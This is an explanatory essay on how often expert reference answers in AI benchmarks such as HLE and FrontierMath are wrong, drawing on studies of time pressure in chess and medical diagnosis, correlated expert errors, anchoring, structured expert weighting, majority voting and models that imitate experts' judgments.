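In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set. Outside experts judged the question, the final answer and the worked solution separately, while several AI models tried each question eight times. Reviewers at Alibaba then decided which questions to accept. For faulty questions that looked fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs, and the Alibaba reviewers chose between the proposals or combined them.

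Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and labeled 689 uncertain, because experts disagreed or because settling them would have required outside references or expertise the team didn't have. The other 73% may include correct answers, because some questions could have failed to pass for being ambiguous, and Zhai and colleagues also repaired flawed worked solutions, which can still end in a correct answer.

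Their test results give a rough estimate of how many questions had a serious fault. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected set than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up about 18% to 33% of the set. This estimate is consistent with FutureHouse's figure, though it includes faulty wording as well as wrong answers.

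### Mathematics benchmarks

Estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems, have risen with closer checking. The research group Epoch AI commissioned the problems from mathematicians and had other mathematicians review each one. In second reviews of a random sample, about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answers and faulty checking scripts.

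Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, all of which had already passed expert review. The revision a month later corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That is six to eight times as high as the earlier estimates, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the 42% may include less serious errors.

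*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller collection that did better. It has 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in the spring of 2026, most of them during a three-day workshop. Contributors entered a question and its answer. If no more than three of five AI models gave the same answer, the contributors had to write out a full solution. Several found mistakes in their reasoning while doing so and changed the answer. Contributors could also see one another's questions and solutions, which exposed more errors, some of them major.

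After the workshop, an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. Further test runs led to four corrected answers, three of which matched the answers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth case, both the mathematician and the model had been wrong.

About 4% of the answers were wrong even after the authors had written out their solutions and colleagues had had a chance to look at them. By September 2026, at least one model had reproduced the reference answer to every question but one. This is good evidence that the remaining answers are correct, because the organisers had asked for answers that were hard to guess, but it isn't conclusive. Stump and colleagues acknowledge that several questions had only a few possible answers, and some models had 20 attempts.

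### Second experts and published proofs

GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how well experts do on other experts' questions. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field chose the reference answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. If a question has one right answer, each remaining disagreement means that the question's author, the second expert or both were wrong, but these figures don't show which.

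Some errors in published mathematics have gone unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood did not find the flaw in it until 1890. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, now expose some errors. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a published proof by Vladimir Shchur, about curves in a kind of negatively curved space, while translating the proof for one of these programs. He and Shchur repaired it in 2019, and the main theorem still held. Cases like this show that peer review misses errors, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because people choose which proofs to formalise. They also show that a correct result can have a faulty derivation. This doesn't matter for a benchmark that scores only final answers, but a system trained to imitate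 the whole solution would learn the faulty step too.

### What predicts a wrong reference?

Differences in difficulty may explain why error rates vary. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 AI models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and rechecked the answer key wherever no more than one model agreed with it. They found two wrong answers in the key, both for a 25-question high-school exam, and none for a college test or a doctoral exam. That error rate of about 3% is well below the rates for expert-written physics.

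Within FrontierMath, however, the hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty than the easier ones. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier (38%). It could repair a smaller share of the faulty problems in the hardest tier, where it had to remove 14% of all problems, compared with fewer than 2% in the other tiers.

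Specialisation makes errors harder to find, whether or not it makes them more common. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and often a single expert could not attempt all the problems within one theme. Outsiders therefore have to learn the methods before they can check a solution. This is one reason the CritPt audit was incomplete and hundreds of HLE questions remain uncertain.

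A lack of independent solvers probably matters more, because someone who only reads a finished solution can accept its faulty reasoning and make the same mistake. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours and the hardest ones take days, so solving every problem twice would take a lot of researchers' time. AI models have made it much easier to get a second solution. Several of the corrections in Leipzig and in *TheoPhysEval* began when a model gave a different answer from the reference solution.

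The last predictor is how organisers select questions. Many benchmark builders want questions that current models can't answer, and those who collected HLE turned submissions away if leading models could solve them. Such a filter lets wrong references through, because a model that solves the problem correctly will appear to fail. If e is the share of submitted questions with a wrong reference, s is the share of sound questions that the model solves, and the model never matches a wrong reference, then

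share of wrong references after filtering = e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

Suppose that 5 of every 100 submissions have a wrong reference. If the model solves 70% of the other 95, the 28.5 it fails get through along with the 5 that have wrong references, which make up 15% of the total. If the model solves 90%, only 9.5 questions with correct references get through, and the share with wrong references rises to 34%, even though the experts made the same number of mistakes.

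## What does a time limit do to an expert's answer?

Some errors in reference solutions, such as the impossible −√2 in the problem about four stars, would probably disappear if the expert spent a little longer checking. Others might remain however much extra time the expert had. To tell the two kinds apart, we need many decisions with known right answers and recorded times, and chess has millions.

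### Chess endgames

A chess "tablebase" stores the result of every position with six or fewer pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. Computers build it by working backwards from finished games. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to label moves from about 200 million amateur games on a free internet server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They counted a move as an error if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move can make those worse, which left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions.

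Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential b, the share of legal moves that are errors. If a position allows ten moves and nine are errors, b is 0.9, and someone moving at random would go wrong 90% of the time. To describe real players, Anderson and colleagues imagined someone who is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular error. In the example, each of the nine errors has a weight of 1 and the sound move has a weight of c, so the player errs with probability 9 / (9 + c). For any value of b, this becomes

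error rate = b / (c − (c − 1)b)

This formula fits the data quite well with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. It gives error rates of about 38% for the amateurs and 8% for the tournament players at b = 0.9, and about 6% and 1% at b = 0.5. Skill doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups, because many of the amateurs had three minutes for the whole game, while top tournaments usually allow hours.

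Difficulty affected the error rate more than skill did. Raising b by 0.2 increased the amateurs' error rate more than lowering their rating by 600 points did. A player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score only about 3% of the points in their games.

In a few common positions, stronger amateurs erred more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues' examples are forced wins in which the worst possible result is a draw, so the stronger players can't have been setting a risky trap. The cause is unclear, but the pattern means that choosing a better expert doesn't guarantee a better answer in every case.

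Anderson and colleagues studied the effect of time using only the three-minute amateur games, which record how many seconds a player had left before each move. The error rate rose sharply once a player had less than about ten seconds left and was nearly flat before that. In positions where b was 0.2 higher, players of middling strength made more errors with over a minute left than they made in the lower-b positions with 8 to 12 seconds left. Extra time improved stronger players' play by a larger proportion, and it helped less where most of the available moves were errors.

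Nobody in these games had time to think for long, even at the start. We therefore can't infer from the flat part of the curve what another ten minutes would have done, or conclude that ten seconds is enough.

### Why slower moves were worse

In the same games, players were more likely to make errors on moves they spent longer on. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found the same pattern in games where professionals had at least two hours each. They compared more than 80,000 moves with the choices of a chess engine, a program that plays better than any human. For each extra minute a player spent on a move, the chance of playing the engine's first choice was 2.3 percentage points lower.

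Players think longer about hard positions, so a higher error rate on slow moves doesn't show that thinking does harm. Suppose a player faces 100 easy positions and 100 hard ones. On the easy ones, the player moves after a minute and errs 5 times. On the hard ones, the player thinks for ten minutes and errs 25 times, but would have erred 40 times after only a minute. The error rate is then 5% for quick moves and 25% for slow ones, even though the extra thought prevented 15 errors.

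Sunde and colleagues describe a player as gathering evidence about the possible moves until one looks good enough. More thinking brings more evidence, which improves the choice. But players stop early when the evidence is clear, so long decisions are mostly those where the evidence was poor. Consistent with this account, among moves of similar difficulty that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock chose better, though only by about 0.06 percentage points per minute.

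Anderson and colleagues found that slower moves were worse even among players facing exactly the same position. So the difficulty must depend partly on the player. One who recognises the position moves at once, while another has to work it out and may fail.

Doctors show a similar pattern. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 hospital residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) diagnosed eight written cases. They took 115 seconds on average when they were right and 129 seconds when they were wrong. Someone collecting reference solutions could therefore treat an unusually slow answer as a warning that the expert found the case hard, but rushing the expert would be a mistake.

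### The same players with less time

A better test of time pressure gives the same people different amounts of time. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) used records from a Dutch chess tournament that added a "blitz" event, with very fast games, in 1998 and 1999. They compared 104 pairs of games, with the same two opponents playing one game at blitz speed and one at regular speed in each pair. The 20 players included Garry Kasparov, then world champion. They counted a move as an error if a chess program rated it below the program's own first choice, and measured the error's size as the difference between the two ratings, in pawns.

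| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time allowed per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss per move | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

With a twenty-fourth of the time, the players lost nearly twice as much per move, and 18 of the 20 did worse. They made only about a third more errors, so most of the extra loss came from larger errors. Even with three minutes a move, they made an error on one move in five, at least by the program's standard.

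Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches in which each player had to complete 40 moves in 150 minutes. Moves that took less than a minute generally lost less than slower ones, as we'd expect if champions move quickly when the choice is easy. But in moves 36 to 40, when players who had run short of time had to hurry to meet the deadline, the quick moves lost more than the slower ones.

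Some psychologists have argued that expert chess depends mainly on fast recognition, so time should matter little to the best players. One piece of evidence is Burns's finding that players' rankings in blitz tournaments accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in their rankings at slower chess. But rankings would stay the same if time pressure made everyone worse by a similar amount, so this can't show that the quality of play held up. Another argument relied on Kasparov's results when he played several masters at once. His performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646, which Gobet and Simon considered a small drop. Vidulich and Tsang report that critics replied that the drop would have moved him from first in the world to about sixtieth.

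In a laboratory experiment by Moxley and colleagues, also described by Vidulich and Tsang, players had five minutes to find the best move in each position while thinking aloud. The researchers compared the first move each player mentioned with the player's final choice. The stronger group kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. For both stronger and weaker players, the final choices were better than the first ideas, especially in the difficult positions.

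### Diagnosis against the clock

Medical experiments have produced more mixed results. In a doctoral thesis, Alqahtani describes one in which 42 residents in Saudi Arabia diagnosed eight written cases. After every case, a computer told a randomly chosen group that they were falling behind, although there was no real deadline. These residents spent 96 seconds per case, compared with 152 in the control group. They scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.51, which means they lost 37% more of the available points.

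This probably happens partly because experts don't finish searching for possible answers. In a later study, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018) found that time pressure reduced the number of plausible alternative diagnoses physicians considered and raised their stress.

Other experiments found no effect on accuracy. PSNet's *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014) summarises a trial by Norman and colleagues in which residents told to be "careful, thorough, and reflective" took 30% longer per case than residents told to be quick, but were no more accurate. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review of this research, includes a similar result from a study of 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors.

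Alqahtani suggests that the cases in Norman's trial were too hard for extra time to matter, since both groups got only about 45% right. The Saudi data offer some support, because time pressure had no statistically significant effect on the four hardest cases or among the more experienced half of the residents. But these comparisons were made after the fact and involved few people, and the result for the hard cases was close to significance (p = 0.08). Norman's residents may also have felt less pressure, because their instructions stressed accuracy as well as speed.

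Another of Alqahtani's experiments suggests that extra time can't make up for knowledge a doctor lacks. It reveals little about time pressure, because the hurried group was only about 12 seconds faster per case. But all the residents chose to spend nearly twice as long on complex cases as on straightforward ones, and they still scored only about 0.25 on the complex cases, compared with 0.80 on the straightforward ones. Only one of the 37 residents correctly diagnosed a case of septic shock following pneumonia.

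Time helps much more if people can look things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions from memory, without a time limit, and then again using a literature search. From memory, they got 34% right, about the same as guessing among the three options. With the search tool, those under high time pressure got 41% right and those under low pressure 65%.

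More time may also not fix errors caused by wrong framing. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* tested a small group of emergency physicians on a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The framing of the case description affected whether they named the clot as a possible diagnosis. Time pressure made them faster but had no significant effect on whether they named it (p = 0.09), though a study this small could easily have missed a real effect.

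People who have framed a problem wrongly may also see no reason to use the time they have. When Staal and colleagues asked residents whether they would have liked to consult other resources, the residents said yes for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the others.

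Extra time helps most with slips and unfinished searches, because the expert already knows enough to fix them. For example, the mathematicians in Leipzig found mistakes while writing out their solutions. Time alone helps much less with missing knowledge or a wrong framing. Fixing those usually takes a reference book, a colleague or an unexpected result. Time also doesn't settle differences of policy, such as those among the Polish trainee judges, who had hours to decide.

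### From minutes to hours

Writing a research paper's code or solving a new physics problem takes hours or days, and the first few minutes may produce nothing. *PaperBench* (2025) asked eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning to reproduce the results of recent papers from scratch. Each of four papers had three independent attempts, but after a week only the best attempt on each paper continued. The human scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because people were still digesting the paper, and passed those of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, only after 24 hours.

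The model is long out of date, but the human results still show how much a grader can miss under a short time limit. Stopping the work after three hours would have mostly measured how quickly people read and set up their code. Proposals that build a long deliberation out of many short ones have the same problem if each person has to start afresh. However, the later scores overstate how well a typical expert would do, because they come from the best of three attempts.

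*PaperBench* notes that people also caught up with AI agents over longer periods in RE-Bench, a set of seven difficult research engineering tasks in machine learning, each designed to take eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which timed people on software work of many lengths, set the pass mark for these tasks at the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. Unless all those runs scored the same, some experts who used the full eight hours must have failed. Across RE-Bench and a larger collection of software tasks, skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

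Experts' average score after eight hours may be well below what they could achieve with more time. If scores are still rising then, as they were in the *PaperBench* attempts, a limit of four or 24 hours would produce a different standard from the same people. Some experts also get more done in eight hours than others. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in their organisation's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it.

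The explanation for slow moves in chess should apply to open-ended work too. If researchers spend a month on one problem and a day on another, the first was probably harder, so comparing their error rates wouldn't show what the extra weeks achieved. It is less certain that difficulty also outweighs skill in open-ended work. In chess, the difficulty measure b is calculated from a complete list of legal moves, each marked as sound or not by the tablebase. Nobody can list every way to analyse a dataset, and often there is no answer key.

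The ten-second threshold doesn't carry over from chess to research. A chess player always has a legal move ready, but a half-written program may not run at all, so a deadline can leave a researcher with no result. Unlike a chess player, who can't take back a move, a researcher can run the code, see that the output makes no sense, and discover that the original idea was wrong. Extra hours can therefore let an expert correct even a wrong framing, provided the expert uses them to run a test that could expose it.

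## Which errors disappear when several experts are combined?

Other experts might correct an error that extra time doesn't. Suppose five people estimate how long a task will take, and one of them has misread the description. Averaging the five estimates shrinks the effect of that mistake to a fifth. If all five have misread it in the same way, averaging doesn't reduce the error at all. A panel therefore helps less when its members' errors are more strongly correlated.

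### The variance of an average

Let each expert's errors have variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together in exact proportion. The covariance, which measures how much two errors vary together, is then rv.

The variance of a sum of n errors is the sum of all their variances and covariances. There are n variances of size v and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv, which makes nv + n(n − 1)rv. An average is the sum divided by n, and this divides the variance by n²:

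variance of the average = [v + (n − 1)rv] / n = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

The table gives the share of one expert's variance that remains.

| Correlation r | 2 experts | 5 experts | 20 experts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% | 60% |

Averaging never removes rv, the part that comes from shared errors that differ from case to case, too high on one and too low on another. It also doesn't remove any bias common to all the experts, which adds to the error. In the earlier example of the ten-hour task, one person's expected squared error was 27, of which 16 came from bias and 11 from noise. If new estimators of the same kind had independent noise, the average of four would have an expected squared error of 16 + 11/4, or about 19, and adding more could not bring it below 16.

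*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) expresses the same loss as an equivalent number of independent experts. A panel of n experts with correlation r is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, five experts are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and an unlimited panel is equivalent to only 3.3.

### Why experts err together

Experts in a field tend to have similar training, use similar methods and look at the same data. Broomell and Budescu built a model to find out which of these most affects how much experts agree. Each expert in the model takes a weighted average of cues, such as medical test results, and adds random noise. The agreement between two experts then depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar their weights are, and the noise. Under most conditions,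 the correlation between the cues had the most influence.

An example shows why. One doctor averages four test results, and another averages four different ones. Each result has a variance of 1, and any two of the eight correlate at 0.5. By the formula above, each doctor's average has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The covariance between the two averages is 0.5, so the doctors' judgments correlate at 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, even though they used none of the same tests.

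Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts, who judged the value of unnamed players from a few statistics. Two of the groups received four statistics per player. In one, the statistics correlated at 0.49 on average and the experts' judgments at 0.77, compared with the 0.85 the model had predicted. In the other, the statistics correlated at 0.74 and the judgments at 0.88, compared with a predicted 0.92.

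Studies of real forecasters, sports pundits, economists and doctors have found correlations of 0.60 to 0.97 between their judgments. The variance formula uses the correlation between their errors, which can differ because experts also agree when they are right.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) tested whether experts err in the same direction, using 40 panels with 698 experts who had given ranges for quantities whose true values later became known. For each answer, Cooke calculated where the truth fell within the expert's range of possibilities. Two experts correlate on this measure if the truth tends to fall toward the same end of their ranges on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.39. If errors in the original units correlate about as strongly, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6 independent experts. AI judges may be no more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective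 Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Biases that professionals share

Experts can also err together because they use the same mental shortcuts. In anchoring, a well-studied effect, people's estimates move towards a number they have just encountered. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after seeing a sentencing demand. Their sentences moved towards the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, and even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

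The three experiments had 42, 39 and 52 participants. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* that the average sentences after high and low demands differed by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations in each experiment. Their meta-analysis combines 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. The gap between answers after high and low anchors averaged 0.84 standard deviations among legal professionals and 0.94 among lay people, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.84 puts the average person who saw a high anchor above about 80% of those who saw a low one.

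Following a number isn't always a mistake. A plaintiff's demand may reflect how serious the injury was. But in experiments that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, clearly irrelevant anchors had nearly as much effect as relevant ones (0.52 and 0.59 standard deviations). Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would make these averages too high. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, still found a large effect after correcting for this. However, random numbers had a weaker effect or none, so the dice experiment may exaggerate how easily an arbitrary number sways a judge.

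A panel can partly cancel the effects of anchoring if each judge has a different number in mind, but not if all the judges have heard the same number from the prosecutor. A reference solution may also act as a shared anchor, so reviewers have a reason to outline their own approach before reading it, as the specialists in the physics audit did.

Overconfidence is another bias that many professionals share. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) describes a study in which senior finance executives predicted the next year's return on the US stock market in 40 quarterly surveys. They gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of the ranges did. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Based on past returns, it should have been about 42 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than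 that.

Changing the procedure can sometimes remove a bias that averaging can't. In another experiment in Berthet's review, management students chose between a safer and a riskier strategy for a company. When the description emphasised gains, 45.5% chose the safer option, compared with 9% when it emphasised losses. Adding more students to either group would not have removed the bias, because everyone in the group had read the same version. But when students first drew a map of the causes and effects, 36.4% chose the safer option under both descriptions. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern.

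These are all differences between group averages, which reveal little about individuals. Berthet criticises the field for neglecting the possibility that some professionals are much less biased than others.

### Are some experts persistently better?

Cooke's structured expert judgment, also called the classical model, tests experts before combining their answers. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten or more calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a median, a low value that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, and a high value that the truth should exceed only 5% of the time.

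Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value. The score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from these proportions by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight.

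*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level.

To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times. A shuffled "expert" might have one person's answer to the first question and a colleague's answer to the next. If the differences were luck, the shuffled panels should score about as well as the real one. But if some experts are consistently bad, shuffling spreads their bad answers across the panel and lowers the good experts' scores. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, when chance would produce two or three such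 studies.

This is strong evidence that luck on individual questions doesn't fully explain the differences between experts. It is weaker evidence that the same people would be better next year, because a person who was tired or careless throughout the exercise would also score consistently badly. The scores also measure how well people express their uncertainty, which is a different skill from finding the right answer. The shuffled panels reproduced the worst scores less well than the best ones, so the evidence for persistently weak experts is stronger than the evidence for persistently excellent ones.

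### The dispute over weighting

Even if some experts are better, weights based on a handful of questions might not identify them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the weights on questions not used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that many about one time in five.

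In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that this procedure is unfair to performance weighting. When it removes a question, it raises the weight of the experts who did badly on that question, then tests them on it. Cooke instead split the questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of these 26 comparisons. In the larger collection of 49 studies, with weights set on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, performance weights did better in 42 studies.

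The performance-weighted panels won mainly by giving narrower ranges. On the test questions, they averaged 0.43 for statistical accuracy and the equally weighted panels averaged 0.54, where a perfect forecaster would average 0.5. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of choosing the questions. Seven of those eight received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions were chosen. Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise in a subject well enough to justify unequal weights.

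How the organisers combine the experts' answers may matter more than which experts they give more weight. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Pooling the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights and then taking the median gave an answer close to 200. Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from equal-weight pooling and 1.65 times the error from performance-weighted pooling. Most of the gain came from pooling the distributions, not from weighting experts by performance. The 1.65 figure also favours performance weighting, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them.

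Averaging works badly here because some guesses are wrong by a factor of thousands, and a few such errors dominate the average. In Cooke's 40 panels, the average of the medians was barely better than a randomly picked expert's answer.

Pooling the experts' distributions also reduces overconfidence, but averaging their ranges does not. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and which both experts consider very unlikely. Pooling the distributions gives a spread from 0 to 11, and this wider spread reflects the experts' disagreement.

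### Votes, discussions and second answers

Many reference solutions are verdicts or derivations, which cannot be averaged. An organiser might instead take a vote or ask the experts to agree on an answer. A cheaper option is to ask the same expert again.

| Method | Level and pattern noise | Occasion noise | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging several experts | Shrinks | Shrinks | Remains |
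| Majority vote | Usually shrinks | Usually shrinks | Remains, and can win more often |
| Discussion, then one verdict | Shrinks unless one member dominates | Shrinks unless one member dominates | Can disappear if someone demonstrates the mistake |
| Asking one person repeatedly | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |

Asking the same person for a second answer may remove little of the error. In the sentencing study by Clancy and colleagues, noise made up 55% of the variance in prison time, and at least 35 of those 55 points were stable differences between judges, which would remain however often one judge answered. Averaging two judges would halve the noise to 27.5 points if they deviate from the mean independently. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that when people estimated correlations, averaging several assessments by one person improved accuracy, but adding people generally improved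 it much more. Second answers should be more useful in fields with a lot of occasion noise, such as software estimation, provided people don't just remember what they said before.

Discussion can remove errors that averaging would leave in the result. If five physicists had averaged their answers to the problem about four stars, the impossible −√2 would have distorted the average. In a discussion, one of them could have corrected the slip by pointing out that the ratio can't be negative. Discussion can even remove an error that everyone else shares, if one person can prove the point. On questions without a proof, though, the first number anyone mentions may anchor the rest. If talking raises the correlation between five experts' errors from 0.3 to 0.6 and does nothing else, the variance of their average rises from 44% to 68% of one expert's. It is safer to collect independent answers before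 the discussion starts, as the US lorry regulator did with its investigators' fines.

A majority vote strengthens whichever answer most experts tend to give. If each expert has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. On a harder yes-or-no question, where each expert has only a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so adding experts makes the result worse. Voting can work with less accurate experts when a problem has many possible answers, because experts who err independently rarely arrive at the same wrong one.

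### When the majority is wrong

A majority can outvote the one expert who is right. Suppose five physicists answer the benchmark question: can a lightly damped particle on a spring ever return to its resting position sooner than a critically damped one? Four remember the textbook rule that critical damping gives the quickest return, and answer no. The fifth works out the motion and correctly answers yes, but is outvoted four to one.

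Suppose a test has 80 ordinary questions and 20 traps of this kind. All five physicists get 90% of the ordinary questions right, and their slips are independent. Only the fifth gets the traps right, so the fifth scores 92 out of 100 and the others score 72 each. A majority vote gets about 79 of the ordinary questions right and none of the traps. Voting removes nearly all the slips but keeps every shared error, so it scores about 13 points lower than the fifth physicist alone.

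An organiser could discover this only if the calibration questions included some traps with known answers. Without them, the fifth physicist looks like the one who disagrees most often. Agreement with colleagues isn't a reliable guide to who is right. In Cooke's 40 panels, the experts who agreed most with the others tended to have better accuracy scores when the panel as a whole was accurate, and worse ones when it was not.

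## Can an imitator be better than the expert it copies?

Like averaging a panel, using a formula to imitate a single expert can reduce noise. The formula can be more accurate than the expert, even if nobody knows which of the expert's past judgments were right. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based only on their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

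For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. This formula is a model of the psychologist, and its weights don't depend on the diagnoses. Goldberg then used the diagnoses to check whether the psychologist or the model was more accurate.

### The lens model equation

The comparison uses the "lens model", in which a judge sees the truth only through a set of cues, here the 11 scores. We can split a psychologist's ratings into a part that the model reproduces and a remainder. We can split the true diagnoses in the same way, using the weighted sum of scores that best predicts them. Neither remainder correlates with any weighted sum of the scores, because otherwise a better set of weights would exist. The correlation between ratings and diagnoses therefore has only two sources, the link between the two predictable parts and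 the link between the two remainders:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the best weighted sum of the scores and the diagnoses.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's model and the judge's ratings.
- G is the correlation between the judge's model and the best weighted sum.
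- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the model in the right direction.

Everything before the plus sign is the earlier formula for agreement between two experts, with the truth in place of one of them.

The model's own predictions have no remainder. For them Rₛ is 1, the second term disappears, and the equation becomes

accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

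For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the model's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08, so the psychologist gets 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 from the first term and 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05 from the second. The total of 0.29 is close to the actual average of 0.28. The model gains about 0.07 by being consistent and loses about 0.05 by using only a weighted sum.

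Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons, so the result didn't depend on testing them on the cases used to build them.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
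| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| The 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a single psychologist | 0.43 |
| Formula based on actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

### What the model drops and what it keeps

A model always gives the same rating to the same scores, so it has no occasion noise. But it keeps the psychologist's weights, so if the psychologist overweights one scale, the model does too. The best possible weights would have given an accuracy of 0.46, which is 0.18 above the typical psychologist. Removing the inconsistency recovered only 0.03 of that gap, and wrong weights account for the other 0.15.

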